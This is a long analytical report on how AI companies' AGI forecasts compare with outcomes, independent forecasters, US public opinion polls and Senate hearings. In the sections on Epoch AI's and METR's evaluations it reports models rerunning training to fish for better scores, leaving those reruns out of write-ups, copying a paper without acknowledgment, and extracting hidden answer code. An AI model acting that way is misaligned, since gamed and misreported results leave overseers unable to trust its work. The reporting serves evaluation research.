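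AI Forecast Ledger found that only one of the five prominent predictions it had settled came true. The writer Benjamin Todd judged the companies much less harshly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he scored several groups against the past 18 months and found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. The two findings are compatible, because a forecast that comes true nine months late fails a pass-or-fail test but is only slightly wrong when scored by the length of the delay.

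The other groups in Todd's comparison underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have done so in September 2026, with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher score than most of his fellow panellists predicted. It had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most.

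The cautious forecasters were right about the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The companies' wrong forecasts in the table are similar, since Altman's forecast about agents and Amodei's 90% forecast were both about how widely other people would use AI. The forecast Altman got right was about what a model could do. These are only a few cases, but they are what you would expect from people who see new models early and have no special knowledge of how other firms work.

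The period Todd looked at was also one of unusually fast progress, which makes anyone who is always optimistic look good. If progress is slow over the next 18 months, the same leaders could have the worst record.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's October 2025 timetable is the best test of a company's dates because it has two deadlines. Altman described both as goals in advance and said OpenAI "may totally fail". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saying that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". Neither man defined "intern" precisely. The Information took it to mean AI research at the level of a research intern, a natural reading that still left open how good the intern had to be.

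OpenAI declared success on 6 September 2026. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company defined an intern as a system that a person directs and that can handle clearly specified research tasks, some of which would occupy a skilled researcher for "a few days". It gave these figures for its research staff:

- By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.
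- Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June they had run for less time than people worked.
- Researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI also had much more computing power.
- Agents succeeded more often at tasks of several lengths. Over half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once.
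- High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

Most of these figures measure activity rather than results. If an agent took eight hours to do what a researcher could do in one, that would count as a full workday, and 3.1 such days would replace about three hours of human work. The success rates are closer to measuring results, but OpenAI used another AI system to grade the tasks and left out those with unclear outcomes. The intervention figure also covers tasks of half a day to a day, shorter than the "few days" in the definition.

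Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. Nobody else has checked the claim. It is still believable because the definition is easy to meet. It describes a good assistant with a supervisor, and many programmers already used agents of that kind. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of its new models reached its "High" level for AI self-improvement. That level, which OpenAI compares to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, is well above an intern.

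OpenAI's goal for March 2028 has become more modest. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described the October 2025 version as a fully autonomous system that could run independent research projects. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI "in tandem with our own researchers" may do a significant fraction of the work. By September OpenAI wanted an AI researcher that works "under human supervision". OpenAI may have changed the goal for safety reasons, since it now says it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It could meet the 2026 goal on time and still be years away from the fully autonomous system it described in 2025.

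### Can AI do the research by itself?

A month after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI published a much harder test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to discover a new way of training AI that was as good as one in a recent human paper. The human method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, with no internet access, and had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

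Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared equal training times and excluded gains from outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%, and most of that seemed to come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), and Sol left them out of its write-up. A person would therefore have to check everything, which would use up much of the time that automation is supposed to save.

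Newer models did better, but the SDPO paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO, which it did not acknowledge, and still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and stopped after several failed experiments, which suggests that finding the right idea was not the only obstacle.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

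These tests do not contradict OpenAI's claim about September, since an intern who does assigned tasks under supervision could easily fail to invent a training method alone. The tests matter more for the March 2028 date, because a "true automated AI researcher" would have to pass a test like Epoch AI's, ideally several times with papers from different fields. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", but also that progress has been exceptionally fast. One task the size of SDPO is weak evidence of how long that automation will take.

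Todd's rule of thumb is that a goal may take up to three times as long as a company leader expects. OpenAI set its March 2028 goal 29 months ahead, and tripling that gives 87 months, or January 2033. The rule is based on short-term forecasts made during a period of fast progress and may not hold over several years, but a range from March 2028 to early 2033 summarizes OpenAI's timetable better than the single date.

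### What independent forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project is a small research group whose best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. It became famous for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. By February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised that figure to about 75%. At that pace, something the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take 16 months.

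In November the group shortened its forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones, both on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development much:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** roughly, a company would rather lose all its human researchers and keep the AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters think this will likely arrive in 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance before 2029.
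- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. They give it a 35–65% chance before 2028.

Sentinel, a forecasting group that monitors global risks, also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *'I was seriously wrong'*. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz thinks an SAR in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, and worries that some people are overreacting.

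The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, got much later dates from its panel. For its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | When asked | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
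| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2047, if this century |
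| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if this century |

### How much of the gap is definition?

An SAR has to be good at one kind of work, whereas the institute's milestone covers every non-physical occupation, from tax law to psychotherapy. A single occupation that is hard to automate could delay that milestone for years. The two groups' dates, 2027 and 2050, are therefore for different milestones, and the 23-year gap between them doesn't measure how much the groups disagree.

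But the AI Futures Project's other milestone, TED-AI, is about as broad as the institute's. TED-AI has to beat top experts at "virtually all tasks", while the institute's milestone requires only 90th-percentile performance but covers "every occupation", which leaves slightly less room for exceptions. Lifland and colleagues still give TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. Their date slips by perhaps a year when they move from the narrow definition to the broad one, so something else must account for the other two decades of the gap.

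Most of that is probably disagreement about recursive self-improvement. Lifland and colleagues think an SAR would quickly build AI that can do everything else. Somebody who doubts this could accept an SAR by 2030 and still expect AI to take until 2050 to master the last professions, because it would have to learn each one from data that nobody has yet collected. For that person, the difference in definitions explains nearly the whole gap. To test this, someone could ask the institute's panel for an SAR date and the AI Futures Project for a date based on the institute's exact wording.

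The gap looks somewhat wider than it is because the institute's experts answered in April and May, before the summer and autumn results that moved so many others. Their dates also understate the gap somewhat, because they assume that the milestone comes this century. If an expert thinks there is an 80% chance of that, a median of 2050 means a 40% chance by 2050, so the even-odds date is later than 2050.

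### Do forecasters follow the companies?

If forecasters followed the companies' dates, their forecasts should have moved when OpenAI published its timetable in October 2025. This is a fairly good test, because the announcement came with a reorganisation but no major new model that could have moved forecasts by itself. About two months later, the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median at that point for an "Automated Coder", AI that a company would rather keep than all its software engineers, was late 2029. OpenAI was promising a full AI researcher, which is harder to build, by March 2028, so Kokotajlo had clearly not adopted OpenAI's timetable.

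Forecasters also reacted coolly to GPT-5 in August 2025, despite Altman's promises. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought that by then AI might manage coding tasks that take people eight hours, but in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he found no very large jump. The length of task that models could do had been doubling about every 135 days that year, which was faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days but slower than he had thought possible.

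Forecasting platforms show much the same pattern. On Metaculus, where volunteers pool their predictions, the median date for a weak form of general AI fell from the early 2040s to the late 2020s in spring 2022, within weeks of Google and DeepMind publishing new models called PaLM and Gato. The forecasters were responding to results, although companies had chosen which results to publish. On the betting site Polymarket, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August 2025 dropped from around 75% to below 20% within hours of the GPT-5 launch. That bet was about a ranking, not AGI, but bettors moved against OpenAI while it was still promoting GPT-5.

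So forecasters discount what companies say, but they still depend on what companies know, especially as public tests become less informative. METR used to provide the main independent measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. R&D World reported that after discarding the cheating attempts, METR estimated a time horizon of 71 hours, with a possible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

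The AI Futures Project had been looking for replacements since the summer. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two inputs: revenue and "coding uplift", or how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They estimate how long the extra speed (uplift minus one) takes to double, then extend the trend. If engineers were working 1.5 times as fast and the extra speed doubled every six months, they would work twice as fast after six months and three times as fast after a year. Both inputs depend on information from the companies.

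The November update relies on company data even more:

| Method | Main input | Where it comes from | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the recent pace of progress | Speed of progress at Anthropic | METR, using Anthropic's data | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up of researchers | Staff's own estimates | Company staff | Mid-2028 |
| Extending levels of automation | Share of research tasks that AI does | A graph from Anthropic | Late 2027 |
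| Speed-up per point on a capability index | Benchmark scores and staff estimates | Partly public, partly company staff | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model | Speed-up caused by AI | METR, using Anthropic's data | February 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their biggest single source.

### How good is the inside evidence?

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled came from an 11-week investigation between August and October 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains that METR's researchers examined the performance of released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, and were confident that extra computing power did not explain it.

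This is much better evidence than an executive's forecast, because METR chose its own methods and could have published an unwelcome answer. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to keep information from competitors, which is a reasonable motive, but readers have to trust METR on the points they would most like to check.

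The central figure is also shaky. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when it included models from other developers. Lifland and colleagues turned "twice as fast, 80% due to AI" into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone. The same figure comes from raising the total to the power of 0.8:

speed-up from AI = total speed-up ^ 0.8

With a total of 2, this gives 1.74, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9. With a total of 1.4, it gives 1.3, with a range from 1.1 to 2.3. Under the group's most aggressive forecast in August, the chance of 1.7 or more by November was under 4%, so 1.74 would be very surprising but 1.3 would not.

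Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and said the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had earlier found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced programmers take 19% longer on their tasks, though they believed they had worked faster. A later experiment pointed to a speed-up of 18% for some of the same programmers and 4% for newly recruited participants, but neither figure clearly differed from zero. The true gain may have been larger, because METR thinks programmers who benefit most from AI were more likely to decline to take part or to withhold the tasks AI helps with most.

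Some outside evidence also suggests that AI progress has sped up, but it doesn't support the idea that AI research done by AI is the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four public measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

### Inside knowledge, incentive and selection

The companies are worth listening to because they have been less wrong than most, and METR's visit roughly confirmed what they had been saying. Mowshowitz asked why anyone needed "three people from METR" to believe it. Outside confirmation was useful because Anthropic was about to sell shares and so had a motive to exaggerate, unlike METR. Forecasters who waited for it lost a few months, but that seems worth the wait because they didn't have to guess how much of the companies' talk was salesmanship.

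Incentives do not explain all the early dates, though. Legg published much the same forecast in 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, and has hardly changed it since. Insiders are also sometimes more cautious than outsiders. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this report, notes that under Anthropic's safety policy, acceleration counts as "dramatic" once AI has plausibly made progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI helped much. Anthropic told investors it might meet that threshold imminently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that it already has.

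Selection is harder to correct for than incentive. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company than people who doubt it, so even a sincere consensus among staff is weaker evidence than it seems. The same applies to former staff. Kokotajlo wrote a well-regarded forecast in 2021, OpenAI hired him a year later, and he left in 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lists "experience at OpenAI" among its sources. Kokotajlo held his views before he joined, but by hiring him OpenAI helped determine which forecaster would later have an insider's authority.

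The forecasts of November 2026 also have less independent support than readers might expect from their number. The AI Futures Project and several of the people Mowshowitz discusses changed their minds within two weeks of one report about one company, so their revisions add little evidence beyond that report. A comparable visit to OpenAI or Google DeepMind would provide more evidence than five more forecasters reading the same redacted pages.

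## Have the companies changed what the public expects?

Many Americans expect AI to improve quickly, and most think it is already moving too fast. No published study shows how much these views come from what the companies say. Pollsters have tracked opinion about AI for years, but their polls are much better at showing what people think than why.

### Anthropic's staff and everyone else

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared what US adults and the company's employees expect from AI. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults online from 11 to 23 August 2026, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll from 9 to 12 August. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), respondents saw eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, and said when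 AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled expert, whether or not anyone would use it that way.

The two groups nearly agreed about what AI could already do. They disagreed about the next four years and about how much time AI saves:

| | US adults | Anthropic staff who responded |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (people with jobs) | 75% |
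| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% (people with jobs) | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (people who use AI at work) | 59% |

The 39% excludes adults who chose "don't know", who made up 12% to 21% of respondents, depending on the question. Including them would lower the figure to between 31% and 34%. The sample also came from people who had signed up to take online surveys, so it missed adults who don't use the internet, and weighting cannot fully correct for that.

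Anthropic wrote the questions, and it benefits when people believe that AI will soon be very powerful. This interest matters less for the public's answers, because an outside firm collected them and other pollsters could ask the same questions. Pew Research Center has independently found a gap between the public and AI experts, which Eileen Yam, who directs its research on science and society, described in an interview with the podcaster Wiblin. But the gap Pew found is mainly about whether AI will be good for people, so the public is warier than the experts as well as slower to expect big advances.

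The staff survey is good evidence that belief in rapid progress is common inside Anthropic, not just in Amodei's essays. It doesn't show that the employees are right. Many of them probably stood to gain from the company's stock market listing three months later, and employees who didn't respond may think differently.

Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ mostly in their experience of AI. Employees certainly see more of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked. But a software company is an unusually good place for AI to save time. Nurses or electricians might be right to expect less from AI in their own jobs, even if the employees are right about theirs.

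The researchers also put each person's answers into the model behind Anthropic's three economic scenarios. The median US adult's answers implied economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, more than twice the usual American rate. The median employee's answers implied 17.1%, above the 15% in the scenario that Anthropic's economists call extreme. Nobody in the survey forecast these growth rates, and many people who expect AI to save them time would be surprised by the growth rate calculated from their answers.

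None of this shows whether Anthropic has influenced the public. If companies had never talked about AGI, the 39% might have been 10%, or about the same.

### How many people think AI is moving too fast?

The AP-NORC Center, which polls for the Associated Press, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that 27% said the speed was "about right". About eight in ten also said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. This was an easy answer to give because respondents could call every goal on the list important, but they did distinguish between the goals to some extent, since only about half said the same about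 promoting innovation.

A poll reported the same month in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs.

The February, May and September polls don't amount to a trend, because differences in wording and sampling could easily explain the changes between them. Opinion seems barely to have changed since February, when 63% of the 5,119 adults in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) chose "too quickly". But Pew also let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Among those who picked one of the three speeds, 75% said "too quickly", so fewer people may have been worried in September than in February. The Economist and YouGov got 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving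 too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Polls do show that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast well before Amodei called for pacing the frontier in September. The preference for caution goes back further. *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (The Daily Beast, 2025) reported that 77% of people in a 2025 Harris poll wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress. That December, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Both questions make caution sound sensible, which probably raised the numbers. Even so, most of the public already wanted what Amodei asked for, so his call could not have created that majority, although his earlier warnings may have contributed to it.

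### Before and after

Following one question over several years is a better way to look for the companies' influence, and Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and has since stayed between 50% and 52%.

Other pollsters have found more movement. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. By March 2026, 55% of Quinnipiac University's respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

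The table puts some of these changes next to what was happening at the companies.

| Period | Statements, releases and incidents | Change in the polls |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to August 2023 | ChatGPT was new; OpenAI released GPT-4; Altman signed a statement on the risk of extinction | More concerned than excited: 38% to 52% (Pew Research Center) |
| August 2024 to June 2025 | Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI; Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | More concerned than excited: 51% to 50% (Pew Research Center) |
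| April 2025 to March 2026 | GPT-5 disappointed many users; Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* | More harm than good in daily life: 44% to 55% (Bloomberg) |
| June 2025 to June 2026 | The same events, then OpenAI's plan for a "personal AGI" | More concerned than excited: 50% to 52% (Pew Research Center) |
| August to September 2026 | OpenAI disclosed its pauses after the Hugging Face break-in and released GPT-6 Astra; two executives declared AGI; Amodei called for pacing | Nobel-level discovery by 2030: 39% to 44% (Sacher and colleagues) |

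The table does not show what caused any of the changes. In the first half of 2023, for example, millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time while well-known scientists were signing warnings. Altman's signature may have contributed to the 14-point rise that Pew found, but nobody can tell how much each cause contributed because they all happened at about the same time.

Statements made without a dramatic new product seem to have had less effect. Amodei gave his warning about entry-level jobs in May 2025, about two weeks before Pew's next survey, and concern did not rise. This is only weak evidence that such statements have no effect, because many people had probably not heard the warning, and Pew's scale could not record any increase in concern among those who were already worried.

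The change in the autumn of 2026 is the most interesting because it concerns what people expect from AI, while most of the other questions measure how they feel about it. Morning Consult repeated Anthropic's questions with 7,613 adults on 17–24 September, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen by five points in a month. With thousands of people in each sample, the rise is probably not due to chance. But OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations also came out between the two surveys, and reading about it could reasonably have led people to expect great discoveries from AI soon, whatever executives said. Implied economic growth hardly changed, from 5.4% to 5.6%, so people seem to have become more optimistic about science without expecting much more from the economy.

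Growing use of AI is another possible cause of longer-term trends. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024.

Anthropic may already have data for a slightly better test. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* notes that Morning Consult drew a separate sample on each of eight days in August. OpenAI announced its first training pause on 18 August, midway through that period. Comparing people who answered just before the announcement with those who answered just after would remove most slow influences, such as growing use of AI. The effect would probably be small, since few people read a company's safety announcement on the day it appears.

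### What experiments have found

Experiments avoid these problems by choosing at random who sees a message. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came close to testing AGI timelines in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In March 2024 they had 2,440 US adults read about AI, and randomly varied whether the text forecast transformative AI for 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave no date. The shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not noticeably change when people expected job losses or how much they supported policies such as retraining and basic income.

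In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about present harms.

So a short text can change how worried people are, but a date alone may not change much else. Neither experiment tested whether people react differently when a forecast comes from a company such as OpenAI rather than from another source.

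A suitable experiment would use two short texts, one promising that AGI will arrive by 2030 and cure diseases, and one warning that it will arrive by 2030 and eliminate jobs. Researchers would attribute each text to a company's chief executive, a university scientist or nobody. With a seventh group that reads nothing, they could separate two effects:

- **The message:** the difference between people who read an unattributed text and people who read nothing.
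- **The source:** the difference between people who read the same text with and without the company's name.

If the baseline share is p and each group has n people, the smallest difference the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

smallest difference = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Dividing Anthropic's August sample into seven groups would have put about 1,570 people in each, enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points from a baseline of 39%. Anthropic could therefore have run the experiment as part of the survey it was already conducting.

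Such an experiment would still measure only the effect of one more message. People in the control group have heard about AI for years, and some of their expectations may already come from the companies, perhaps without their knowing it. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Americans' main sources of information about AI include social media, traditional news and science communicators, all of which regularly repeat what companies say.

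### Who trusts AI companies?

Few Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. When Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through YouGov at the end of 2025, 15% trusted the companies with these decisions, while 43% trusted independent experts, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*. The companies also ranked below governments and international bodies.

Anthropic had little reason to invent a result so unflattering to its industry, although the result does support its case for regulation. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found something similar when it asked who should determine the development of advanced AI. Technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientists. Gallup asked more broadly about all businesses that use AI, and found that 27% of respondents trusted them at least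 somewhat to use it responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%.

In September 2026, Axios reported that AI labs were panicking about how much the public disliked AI and data centres.

Opinion outside the United States is often less negative. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether AI made them more concerned or more excited. Half of Americans were more concerned, compared with a median of 34% across the countries and 16% in South Korea. South Koreans use the same American chatbots and can read the same predictions from Altman and Amodei. The companies' statements therefore cannot explain most of the difference between countries, which may have more to do with how people feel about technology, employers and government. The statements could still have raised or lowered concern everywhere.

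In December 2025, Anthropic used a version of Claude to interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the same person usually felt both hope and alarm. The participants already used Claude and were willing to talk to it about AI, so they don't represent the population of any country. Still, the finding suggests that a single question about whether people are concerned or excited can miss that many are both.

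### Can a promise turn into a fear?

People who distrust a company can still believe part of what it says, depending on what they distrust. "AI will do most work, and you will be better off" makes one claim about what AI can do and another about who benefits, and a listener can believe the first while rejecting the second.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will do most paid work, and only a 20% chance that they will be better off if it does. They then have a 32% chance of losing out (0.4 × 0.8) and an 8% chance of benefiting, by their own estimate. If a company persuades them that the chance of AI doing most paid work is 60%, but doesn't change their mind about who benefits, the chance of losing out rises by 16 percentage points, to 48%, and the chance of benefiting rises by only 4, to 12%. If they hadn't believed the company's claim about AI's abilities, neither estimate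 would have changed.

Americans seem to distrust the companies' motives more than their technical claims. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May what AI companies were trying to do, and 78% said replace workers, 78% said gain power and 71% said advance science. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. If people mostly thought the companies exaggerated what AI could do, more of them should have found its progress disappointing.

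The companies all promise in their plans that AGI will benefit everyone, but this has not persuaded many people. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one.

Jobs are the clearest example. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this relationship was very similar among US workers and Anthropic's staff. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that when a company convinces people its models can do their jobs, it may also convince them that they will lose those jobs.

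*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University poll that asked people to choose between two descriptions of much the same change. In the poll, 64% agreed that AI would undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks, while 36% agreed that it would help us find greater purpose by freeing us from most routine tasks. The wording slightly favored the pessimistic description, because replacing people in "most tasks" is a bigger change than freeing them from "most routine tasks", but the wording probably doesn't explain the whole 28-point gap.

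The fear of job losses has grown since 2024. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who think AI will mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%, so the increase probably came mostly from people who had been unsure or had expected little difference. Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, found a rise from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026. The rise was steepest among adults under 30, whose trust in businesses' use of AI also fell sharply. This is consistent with distrust making people fear what companies promise, but a difficult market for entry-level jobs could have caused both the fear and the distrust.

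The companies have also spread this fear directly. Amodei has told people to expect heavy losses of entry-level office jobs, and Anthropic sells tools that do some of that work. Deep Ganguli, who leads the Anthropic team that studies Claude's effect on the labour market, said it felt as if the company might be "speaking out of both sides of our mouths" (quoted in Hvylya's *Both Sides of Our Mouths*). Some people who tell pollsters they expect fewer jobs may have believed Amodei's warning, while others may have heard OpenAI promise abundance and not believed it.

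## How have the companies' plans changed the policy debate?

The companies' plans have changed what American politicians discuss, and some of the positions they take, much more than they have changed the law. Political scientists call it agenda setting when a company gets decision-makers to pay attention to an issue, or to think about it in a particular way, even if no law follows.

### What senators heard

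A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed the 15 hours of testimony to see how industry witnesses described AI and which of their descriptions senators repeated. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped short passages from the hearings by theme. Ten of the witnesses came from industry, but the study gives the total as 21 in one place and 16 in another, so industry's share was either just under half or nearly two-thirds.

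The clearest example concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, in May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to fight climate change and cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the second, in July, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the caveat. Leach found that senators often dropped such qualifications.

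Senators and industry witnesses also tended to agree that AI was inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker both compared it to a genie that nobody could put back in the bottle. Leach calls the remaining theme AI nationalism, the belief that American companies build American values into AI and that heavy regulation is foreign to those values. One chief executive warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach, and Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that would strengthen "open markets, open societies, and democracy".

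Leach concludes that senators took these ideas from industry, but the order of the quotations doesn't always support this. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, four months before Dally did at the third. Coons also spoke at the first hearing, but the warning about China's approach came at the fifth. Senators may have heard these ideas from companies in private or already held them. The hearings are good evidence that senators and companies thought alike, but weaker evidence of who persuaded whom.

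Senators who believed AI was inevitable still proposed strict rules. At the first hearing, Altman and another witness suggested creating a new agency, and Altman proposed that it license the most capable models. That September, within four months of the hearing, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed an independent body with the power to license advanced AI. Congress never passed their proposal.

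### The race with China

AI nationalism has since become the main argument against slowing AI down. Its proponents argue that whoever builds AGI first will gain a large and perhaps permanent military and economic lead, and that China is close enough to get there first if American companies slow down. They believe a world in which the Chinese Communist Party controlled AGI would be worse than one in which democracies did, so they conclude that the United States must keep going as fast as it can.

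Altman made a version of this case in a July 2024 newspaper article that described a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Chiang quotes a White House passage describing "unquestioned and unchallenged" global dominance in technology as a national security imperative. The commission wanted to race to AGI specifically, whereas the White House passage is about technology in general.

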